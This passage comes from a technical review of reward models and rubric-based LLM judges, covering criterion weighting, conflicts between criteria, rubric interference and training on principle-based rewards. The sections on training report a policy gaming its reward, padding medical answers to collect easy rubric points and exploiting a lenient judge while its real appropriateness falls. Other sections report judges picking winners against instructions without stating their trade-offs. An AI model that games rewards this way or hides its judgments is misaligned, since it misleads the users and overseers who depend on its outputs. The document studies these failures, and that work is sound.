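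Accuracy was notably lower when length and correctness counted equally. Yu and colleagues suggest that RewardAnything then had the same difficulties as ordinary reward models. But RM-Bench labels the correct answer as better whatever the principle, so a model can lose points by following the principle. A model that perfectly followed the principle "only length counts" would score close to zero.

The same problem affects the comparison of principles that differ in clarity. Naming two goals without ranking them could lower accuracy below that of the vague principle. Yu and colleagues explain that an unranked list leaves the model to balance competing goals. A simpler explanation is that the vague principle leaves RewardAnything with its default preferences, which probably favour correct answers already, while "accurate and detailed" gives a long, wrong answer credit for its detail.

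Yu and colleagues quote the principle as "accurate and concise" when they discuss this result, but their list of principles has "accurate and detailed". The difference matters because, on the hard split, the correct answer would usually be favoured for both accuracy and concision under the quoted wording, so a drop in accuracy would be a real failure to follow the principle.

The structured principle did best of the three. Its last rule, that a short correct answer always beats a long wrong one, describes the hard split almost exactly. The gain is therefore good evidence that it helps to anticipate a likely conflict and say how to resolve it, but weak evidence that longer principles help in general. A bad answer can earn credit for meeting any goal the user names, so a kettle manufacturer who adds "friendly" to "accurate" should also say how to choose when the friendlier answer is wrong.

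Rubrics with points have the same problem. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a plain answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, but a wrong answer gets a higher total because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing were the only criteria and each had a weight of 1/3, the correct answer would score 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3.

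Correctness outweighs every combination of the other criteria only if its weight exceeds the sum of theirs. A strict order of three yes-or-no criteria therefore needs weights such as 4, 2 and 1. If the weights keep doubling, the top weight among ten criteria is 512 times the lowest. Few people would choose such weights unprompted, and it is much easier to write "correctness comes first".

Weights can also mislead when criteria are related. *Not All Criteria Matter* points out that overlapping criteria, such as "concise" and "no unnecessary words", reward the same quality twice. Other criteria make sense only if an earlier one is met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a simple weighted sum ignores these dependencies and can give a response unearned credit. For example, an answer that clearly explains why water boils at a higher temperature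 in Denver should get no credit for clarity, because water boils at a lower temperature there.

### Comparisons that the criteria do not settle

Often the user gives neither an order nor weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, work out when a list of criteria settles a comparison anyway. For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if response A does better, −1 if response B does better, and 0 if they are equal. Let W be the set of weightings that the user's instructions allow, with the weights in each adding up to 1. A's advantage under a weighting w is

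u(w) = Σ w_k x_k

The smallest and largest values of u over all the weightings in W are the endpoints of an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, A wins under every allowed weighting, and if it is all below zero, B does. Pan and colleagues say a verdict has "specification support" only in these two cases. Otherwise, the judge has to add something the user did not say.

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Response B recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria: naming two options, mentioning the cost, selecting one option, and using at most 12 words. A meets the first two and B meets the others, so x = (+1, +1, −1, −1). Suppose the allowed weightings range from (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) to (0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35). At the two ends,

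u = 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = +0.4

u = 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.4

The interval runs from −0.4 to +0.4, so the rubric supports neither response. If the user adds that the two criteria A meets carry at least 60% of the weight, the interval becomes +0.2 to +0.4, and A wins.

When the user says nothing at all about weights, except that every criterion counts for something, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This is known as Pareto dominance. Any other pair is either equal on every criterion or a conflict. With d criteria, each favouring A, B or neither, there are 3^d possible patterns, and

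3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1

of them are conflicts. That is 2 patterns out of 9 for two criteria, 180 out of 243 (74%) for five, and about 97% for ten. Real conflicts are less common than this, because a response that is better in one respect is often better in others. But a long rubric without priorities will still leave many comparisons open.

### What judges do with a conflict

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges detect these conflicts. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, compared on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. One answer dominates the other in 2,566 pairs, the two are equal in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345.

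In the main test, the judges received a list showing which response was better on each criterion, so they did not have to read the responses. The instructions told them to answer "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, and not to invent weights or priorities or go by the majority of the criteria. Six open-weight models, all without reasoning, were correct on every pair where one response dominated or the two were equal, but did much worse on the conflicts.

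| Judge | Conflicts in which it picked a winner | Conflicts in which it picked the same response in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |

The range from 9% to 81% combines two kinds of error: position bias and judges resolving the trade-off themselves. When Pan and colleagues swapped the responses, GLM-4-9B still chose the same position in 57% of the conflicts, so most of its errors reflect position bias rather than a judgment about the criteria. The last column is a better measure of the second kind of error. In all 577 choices it covers, the judge picked the response that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding by majority.

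Reasoning almost eliminated the errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning on every possible pattern of five criteria, and the models picked a winner in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts. The models also got all 3,402 other items right, so they were not just answering "underdetermined" every time.

Judges normally have to read the responses and assess each criterion too. Pan and colleagues gave three reasoning models the original text of 200 conflicts, in both orders, with the same instruction not to pick a winner. Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 84 of the 400 cases, Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest of the three, in none.

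Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and left the trade-off open. GPT-6.1-sol now picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, although its own assessment of the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases (29.8% of the total), it did not state why one criterion should outweigh another. They call this "silent value completion". The two conditions used different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change.

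The format may also affect how often a judge omits its reason. In a test with open-ended questions and room for explanations, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner despite a conflict in 36 cases and omitted its reason in only six of them. A developer who wants to know a judge's trade-offs should therefore ask the judge to state them in its output.

A clear rule is not enough when the judge and the user assess the criteria differently. MultiPref is a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. On 23 pairs, all four raters agreed on every criterion, and the criteria favored different responses. Despite a rule against picking a winner when criteria conflict, GPT-6.1-sol picked one in 16 of 45 valid cases, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each time, the judge's own assessments of the criteria differed from the raters' and did not conflict,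 so it followed the rule correctly by picking a winner.

Two people who agree on the criteria and their priority can still prefer different responses because they disagree about which one is, for example, more helpful. Pan and colleagues applied Pareto dominance to MultiPref raters' own assessments and compared the results with each rater's overall choice. The results differed from the rater's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Disagreement rose to 28.8% when they used the average assessment of the other three raters instead. Raters may adjust their ratings on each criterion to fit their overall choice, which would make the 0.6% too low and explain some of the increase.

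### Judging a whole list at once

The verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria the judge sees. In the tests with OpenAI's 57 rules, judges became more lenient when they received the full list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this effect "rubric interference". It measures the effect by judging a criterion alone and in a list, comparing short lists with longer ones, reordering the criteria, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

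On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on a criterion judged alone and in a list 88.7% of the time. All the verdicts for a conversation matched in only 36% of conversations, since a single changed verdict rules out a full match. If changes were independent, the 88.7% rate would leave 34% to 38% of conversations with eight or nine criteria unchanged, which is close to the actual figure. Repeating a judgment without changing the list gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so ordinary variation explains only a small part of the effect.

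Qwen3-32B scored criteria differently when they appeared in a list than when they appeared alone, and longer lists increased the difference. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4, the average difference rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. After the researchers added irrelevant criteria from other conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores the same for only 20% of the questions.

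The simplest remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call. This multiplies the number of calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that it raises the cost by much less. The interference paper proposes SARA, a training method that needs no human labels and teaches a model to judge each criterion in a list as it would judge that criterion alone. The model first writes its evaluation of the whole list. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes the analysis of each criterion with the other criteria removed, and training moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's.

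With SARA, Qwen3-8B's scores all matched on 59% of ResearchQA questions, up from 22%. The gains were smaller on HealthBench. The table shows the HealthBench results, including how often each judge agreed with GPT-4.1.

| Judge | Same verdict alone and in a list, before SARA | After SARA | Agrees with GPT-4.1, criterion alone, before SARA | Agrees with GPT-4.1, in a list, before SARA | In a list, after SARA |
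|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 87.4% | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 90.3% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 88.1% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

SARA treats a model's verdicts as better when it judges each criterion separately, but the table gives only mixed support for this. Before training, the two 8-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged all the criteria together. Training Qwen3-8B to match the verdicts it gave separately made it more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 by 4 points. These differences are uncertain because the test set contained only about 50 conversations and GPT-4.1 can be wrong. The paper acknowledges that related criteria can provide useful context, which SARA cannot distinguish from interference.

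Results from studies with human labels are also mixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that in earlier work on essays and instruction-following, judges tended to agree more with people when each criterion had a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on about 5,000 judgments with human labels, showing them either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Both methods led to the same conclusions about how the judges compared with cheaper classifiers. Interference can therefore change many individual verdicts without much affecting such a comparison.

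People's impression of one quality also influences their scores for others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it for 12 language models and for human raters on two sets of school essays. On each set, the more affected of the two human raters showed a halo at least as strong as any model's. A halo does not by itself make a language model a worse rater than a person, though judging criteria separately may still be worthwhile.

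### Deferring, declaring or filling the gap

There is no agreement on what a judge should do when the stated criteria don't settle a comparison. It could decline to pick a winner, pick one and state the trade-off it used, or decide as a sensible reader would. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the word "discretion" for the freedom that principles leave to whoever applies them. It also separates conflicts, where the judge must rank one principle above another, from cases where no principle favours either response.

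Pan and colleagues argue for deferring unless someone supplies a trade-off. Every verdict then follows from what the user said, but there are fewer verdicts. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated conversations on four criteria, Pareto dominance decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The rest included exact ties as well as conflicts. A developer who has to show the user one of two drafts still needs some way to choose when there is no verdict.

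Setting explicit limits on how much each criterion can count settles more comparisons. Pan and colleagues allowed each of the four criteria to have any weight from 0.20 to 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A's advantage is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins. This settled another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. They also tried raising the upper limit for safety to 0.55. When safety alone favours B, A's advantage can be as low as 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the judge defers. Because both sets of limits are explicit, readers can compare them and object to either.

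The extra verdicts were less reliable, disagreeing with the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for Pareto dominance. When Pan and colleagues inferred the weights from up to four of a MultiPref rater's earlier choices, 16 of the 106 extra verdicts they could check (15%) were wrong. Declaring a trade-off makes it easier to criticise, but it may still not be the one the user wanted.

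One argument for letting a judge rank unranked principles itself is that nobody writes complete instructions. If a rubric lists correctness and a friendly closing without ranking them, the judge should still prefer "Paris" to a friendly wrong answer, because any reasonable person would know that correctness matters more. If the judge declined to choose in such cases, principles would be tedious to write, because the user would have to rule out every absurd trade-off.

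Sensible readers often disagree about whether a response follows a set of principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) asked three strong models of the time whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two of the models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, not to mistakes. For example, the models disagreed over whether a response about loan-approval algorithms needed a disclaimer.

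More agreement among models would not necessarily solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made language models agree more with one another, but not with people. Models may fill gaps in a rubric the same way because they share default preferences, such as the one for verbose, formal answers that Ghate and colleagues measured.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the problem to law, where judges fill gaps in statutes but must follow rules of interpretation and face review by higher courts. It suggests revising a rule when interpreters disagree about it, and giving models explicit instructions on how to interpret the rest. A developer could do something similar by running several judge models on a sample of responses and asking the user to settle the conflicts on which they disagree.

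A judge can reasonably fill a gap in the principles when almost any user would fill it the same way, for example by ranking correctness above a friendly closing. When users would differ, it should state the trade-off it made, or defer to the user if a wrong choice would have serious consequences. A generative reward model can do all of this in its written judgment. With a scalar model, any difference between two scores ranks one response above the other, so the user has to state the trade-off in the principle beforehand.

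## What happens when a model is trained on the resulting reward

A principle that works for choosing between finished answers can fail as a training target. Both Denver answers are correct, so "prefer the concise answer" safely picks the short one. But a policy trained on that principle can write any answer, including "Hot.", which is even shorter. If the reward model scores only concision, reinforcement learning will push the policy towards answers like that.

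### Why a good judge can give a bad training signal

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. In training, the policy generates its own responses, and any kind that the reward model overrates becomes more common. Errors too rare to affect a benchmark score can therefore matter a great deal. If a reward model overrates one response in a thousand, the error would hardly change its benchmark score. But a training run with 300 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produces 153,600 responses, and the reward model would overrate about 154 of them.

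Such an error can make the overrated kind of response much more common, because the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model writes this kind of response 0.1% of the time, and the response's reward is one point higher than that of any other. With β at 0.1, the odds of writing it rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the ideal policy writes it 96% of the time.

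A judge with good average accuracy can still have a large gap of this kind. *Autorubric* tested Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in its own training run, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge classified the length of 81% of the responses correctly, but it recognised only 14% of the overlong ones, compared with 70% of those that were too short. A policy trained with this judge could usually pad its answers without a penalty.

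The reward also has to separate the responses that the current policy writes. If they all score 4, training has nothing to reinforce. The standard formula for the direction of learning makes this exact:

gradient of the average reward = average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's weights that makes response y more likely. When every response gets the same reward, r always equals r̄ and the gradient is zero. Yu and colleagues therefore write that a good reward model needs enough variance in its scores as well as accuracy.

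The reported score variance on RABench is 1.46 for RewardAnything, 1.38 for GPT-4.1 and 123 for a scalar Skywork model. These figures are a poor guide to training. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without adding any information. GRPO, the method used to train RewardAnything, cancels this change by dividing by each group's standard deviation. RABench's responses also come from ten different models. A reward model could easily distinguish a 1-billion-parameter model's answer from GPT-4.1's and still give the same score to eight responses from one policy.

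Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the gaps between scores. In a group of four responses, scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 produce the same update signals as scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4: +0.58 for each of the top three and −1.73 for the last. If the 4 was a random error by the judge, training still pushes the policy away from that response as hard as if it had scored 1. This probably gets worse as training goes on, because the policy's responses become more alike and random errors account for more of the differences between their scores.

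### A written safety principle as the only reward

Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset, without any preference labels. RewardAnything based the reward entirely on the safety principle they had written outside their pool of 200. The principle puts safety and avoiding needless refusals first, followed by warmth, appropriate humour and helpfulness, which count equally. It also ranks content and tone above presentation. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts using the Skywork model, which they chose for its results on the safety part of RM-Bench.

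On XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, the policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork-trained policy. It kept a high refusal rate on unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were sympathetic and suggested alternatives. GPT-4.1 also compared the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, and clearly preferred this policy's answers to the other two models'.

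In one published example, the user asks how to slash an ex-partner's tyres, and the original Qwen3-8B and both trained policies refuse. The original model answers in 64 words and suggests talking to a friend or a counsellor. The Skywork-trained policy answers in 40 words, mostly about legal consequences. The policy trained with RewardAnything takes 125 words, starting with the user's hurt feelings and ending with encouragement. In this example, training mainly changed the tone and length.

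The case study is decent evidence that a few sentences can replace a preference dataset for a purpose like this one, which would save a developer a lot of work. It is weaker evidence that the wording of the principle shaped the policy, because the two policies were trained with different reward models, and RewardAnything might have produced a warm, helpful policy even under the principle "good responses are preferred". The slight drop in wrong refusals could be due to chance. If a model refuses 5% of 250 safe prompts, the standard error of that rate is 1.4 percentage points.

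GPT-4.1 is also not an independent judge here. It was one of the four models whose scores RewardAnything learned to predict, so a policy trained with RewardAnything was partly trained to produce responses that GPT-4.1 would score highly. The policy and the reward model also both started as Qwen3-8B, and a reward model may be less likely to detect mistakes that it would make itself.

A reversal test could show whether the principle controls the reward. A developer would train one copy of a policy on "prefer the concise answer" and another on "prefer the comprehensive answer", with the same reward model, prompts and settings. If it does, the two policies' answers should differ in length and detail. The developer should also track qualities that neither principle mentions, because the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tried made a policy's answers more confident as well as shorter.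 Yu and colleagues list the difficulty of predicting all of a principle's effects as a limitation of their work.

### Training on many principles at once

Wang and colleagues used the generative RLBFF reward model to train Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from. They paired each prompt with a principle and took both from the reward model's training data, so this did not test unseen principles.

The reward model saw the principle, but the policy did not. The policy therefore could not learn to be brief under one principle and thorough under another. If p(P | x) is the probability that principle P accompanies a prompt like x, the best it could do was to maximise an average:

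r(x, y) = Σ p(P | x) · S(P, x, y)

The principles do not appear on the left-hand side of the equation, so the policy is trained on an ordinary fixed reward, although one built from reasons that people gave.

The table shows the results. MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Arena Hard v2 compares each model's answers with o3-mini's, so a score of 50 means the two are on par.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
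|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B trained with the Bradley–Terry model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B trained with RLBFF | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 | 64.2 |

RLBFF added 11.6 points on Arena Hard v2, compared with 3.5 for the Bradley–Terry model. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. RLBFF brought an open model roughly level with two leading reasoning models of early 2025, at less than 5% of their running cost.

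It is unclear how much of this is due to the principles. The RLBFF model reasons before it scores and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't, and the two have different base models. The three benchmarks also measure general quality, as judged by language models, and not whether the trained policy's answers satisfy the principles used to reward them.

### Higher rubric scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of failure. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. A language model judged each rubric criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts.

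The paper then scored the policy in two ways on HealthBench. "Rubric coverage" uses detailed criteria specific to each conversation, like those used in training. "Appropriateness" measures whether the response gets the main decision right, for instance by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. It uses criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same happened in all three training runs and with the larger Qwen3-8B.

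After training, the policy's answers were four times as long. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria, so the drop might partly reflect how it interpreted them. As a check, two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model's answer.

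| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training, though DeepSeek's ratings varied a good deal between training runs. Both rated the writing better, so rubric training doesn't always do harm. In science the two judges disagreed almost completely, so a developer who used only one would have concluded either that training had helped or that it had done harm.

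Part of the damage looks like the policy exploiting its judge. Before training, a judge from the same model family as the reward judge passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria. The policy had moved towards answers that this family of judges rates more generously than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek could be too strict about long answers, but the blind comparisons make it less likely that this is the full explanation.

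### How adding up criteria rewards padding

A policy can also raise its reward by collecting the easy points that let a friendly wrong answer outscore "Paris", even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. A correct decision about urgent care may add no more reward than a reminder to drink water, and a small model can produce the reminder far more reliably.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. In the table, "grouped" means the judge saw the same criteria, word for word, in groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. ProRubric is the paper's proposed fix.

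| Edit to the answer | Sum of criteria | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the sum, deleting the most important advice barely lowered the reward, while adding one extra medical term raised it by 7.3 points. If the effects add up, an answer with both edits would score more than six points higher than the original.

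ProRubric uses a language model once, before training, to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five "dimensions". In urgent medical cases, these are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. ProRubric also gives each dimension a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". A dimension earns its points only if the response meets all its criteria and the failure clause does not apply.

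A small example shows why grouping changes the incentive. Suppose the policy gets the decision about urgent care right 30% of the time and mentions water 90% of the time, and the two criteria have equal weight. Under a sum, the average reward is

(0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6

and an improvement of one percentage point in either criterion adds 0.005. If both must hold and the two are independent, the average reward is

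0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The policy now gains 0.009 from an extra point on the decision, the harder criterion, which is three times the 0.003 it gains from an extra point on the reminder.

Putting many criteria in one dimension may stop the reward from distinguishing between the policy's responses. If a dimension has ten criteria and each holds independently in 70% of responses, all ten hold in only 2.8%. In about 80% of groups of eight responses, every response would then fail the dimension, so that dimension would give GRPO no training signal. In practice, ProRubric's judge gives one verdict on a rewritten description of each dimension, so it may pass more responses than this calculation suggests.

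With ProRubric, coverage rose to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8. The answer about the baby's fever shrank to 5,300 characters and met both physicians' criteria. But appropriateness was still 17 points lower than for the untrained model. According to the paper, the untrained model scores well on appropriateness because it gives conservative answers that miss most of the detailed requirements. That describes the trade-off fairly, although a worried parent might reasonably prefer the conservative answer. The table of edits also suggests that some of the old incentive remains under ProRubric, because the reward for naming an item exactly offsets the penalty for deleting the key advice.

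### How much the sum explains

The paper argues that the collapse comes from how the criteria are combined, and it tests several alternatives. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change appropriateness. A penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness.

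These tests are good evidence that the sum is one cause of the loss in medicine, but not that it is the main one. ProRubric's gain of 10.8 points recovers only 38% of the 28-point loss. Having the judge score the whole rubric at once, without any grouping, recovered nearly 40%, so on appropriateness alone the simplest alternative did about as well as ProRubric. The exploitable judge and the gaps in the rubrics presumably account for some of the remaining loss.

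Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on example responses from the same rubric collection, without any reward, raised coverage about as much as ProRubric did and left appropriateness above the untrained model's. This weakens the case for reinforcement learning in general, although fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by only 0.1. If a developer already has good example answers, imitating them may be the safer choice. A principle-following reward model is most useful when no such examples exist, but then the developer has less to check the trained policy against.

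### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

There is some evidence that benchmark scores for general quality predict the results of training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with performance in downstream use. But RewardBench 2 doesn't test whether a reward model follows a stated principle, and Zhou and Li say they did not test whether RMGAP scores predict the results of training.

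The two training experiments with principle-following reward models allow a rough comparison of benchmark scores with training results, though neither team designed them for this purpose. RewardAnything beat the Skywork model on RABench and trained the better policy. The generative RLBFF model also trained a better policy than the Bradley–Terry model, even though it scored lower on PrincipleBench. RM-Bench, unlike PrincipleBench, ranked these two models in the same order as their policies, with 86.2% for the generative model and 78.5% for the Bradley–Terry model.

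With two reward models, a benchmark has a 50% chance of ranking the better one first by luck, so one correct ranking and one incorrect one are no evidence either way. Five reward models would be much more informative, because the chance of ranking all five correctly by luck is 1 in 120. A researcher would train the same policy with each reward model, under several principles absent from all five models' training data, and ask people how well the resulting answers follow each principle. General quality needs a separate score because both teams measured it and a policy can improve on it while ignoring the principle.

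The researcher should also have people label some of the trained policies' responses and test each reward model on them. If a reward model judges 85% of benchmark pairs correctly but only 60% of pairs generated by the policy trained on its reward, the policy has exploited it, and the size of the drop measures how much.

A benchmark that scored criteria one at a time would miss one source of failure even if it passed this test. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the summed and grouped rewards used identically worded criteria, but the policies trained on them differed by about nine points in appropriateness. A judge's accuracy on each criterion can't predict that difference. The benchmark would have to test the combined reward on answers that trade the key advice for easier points.
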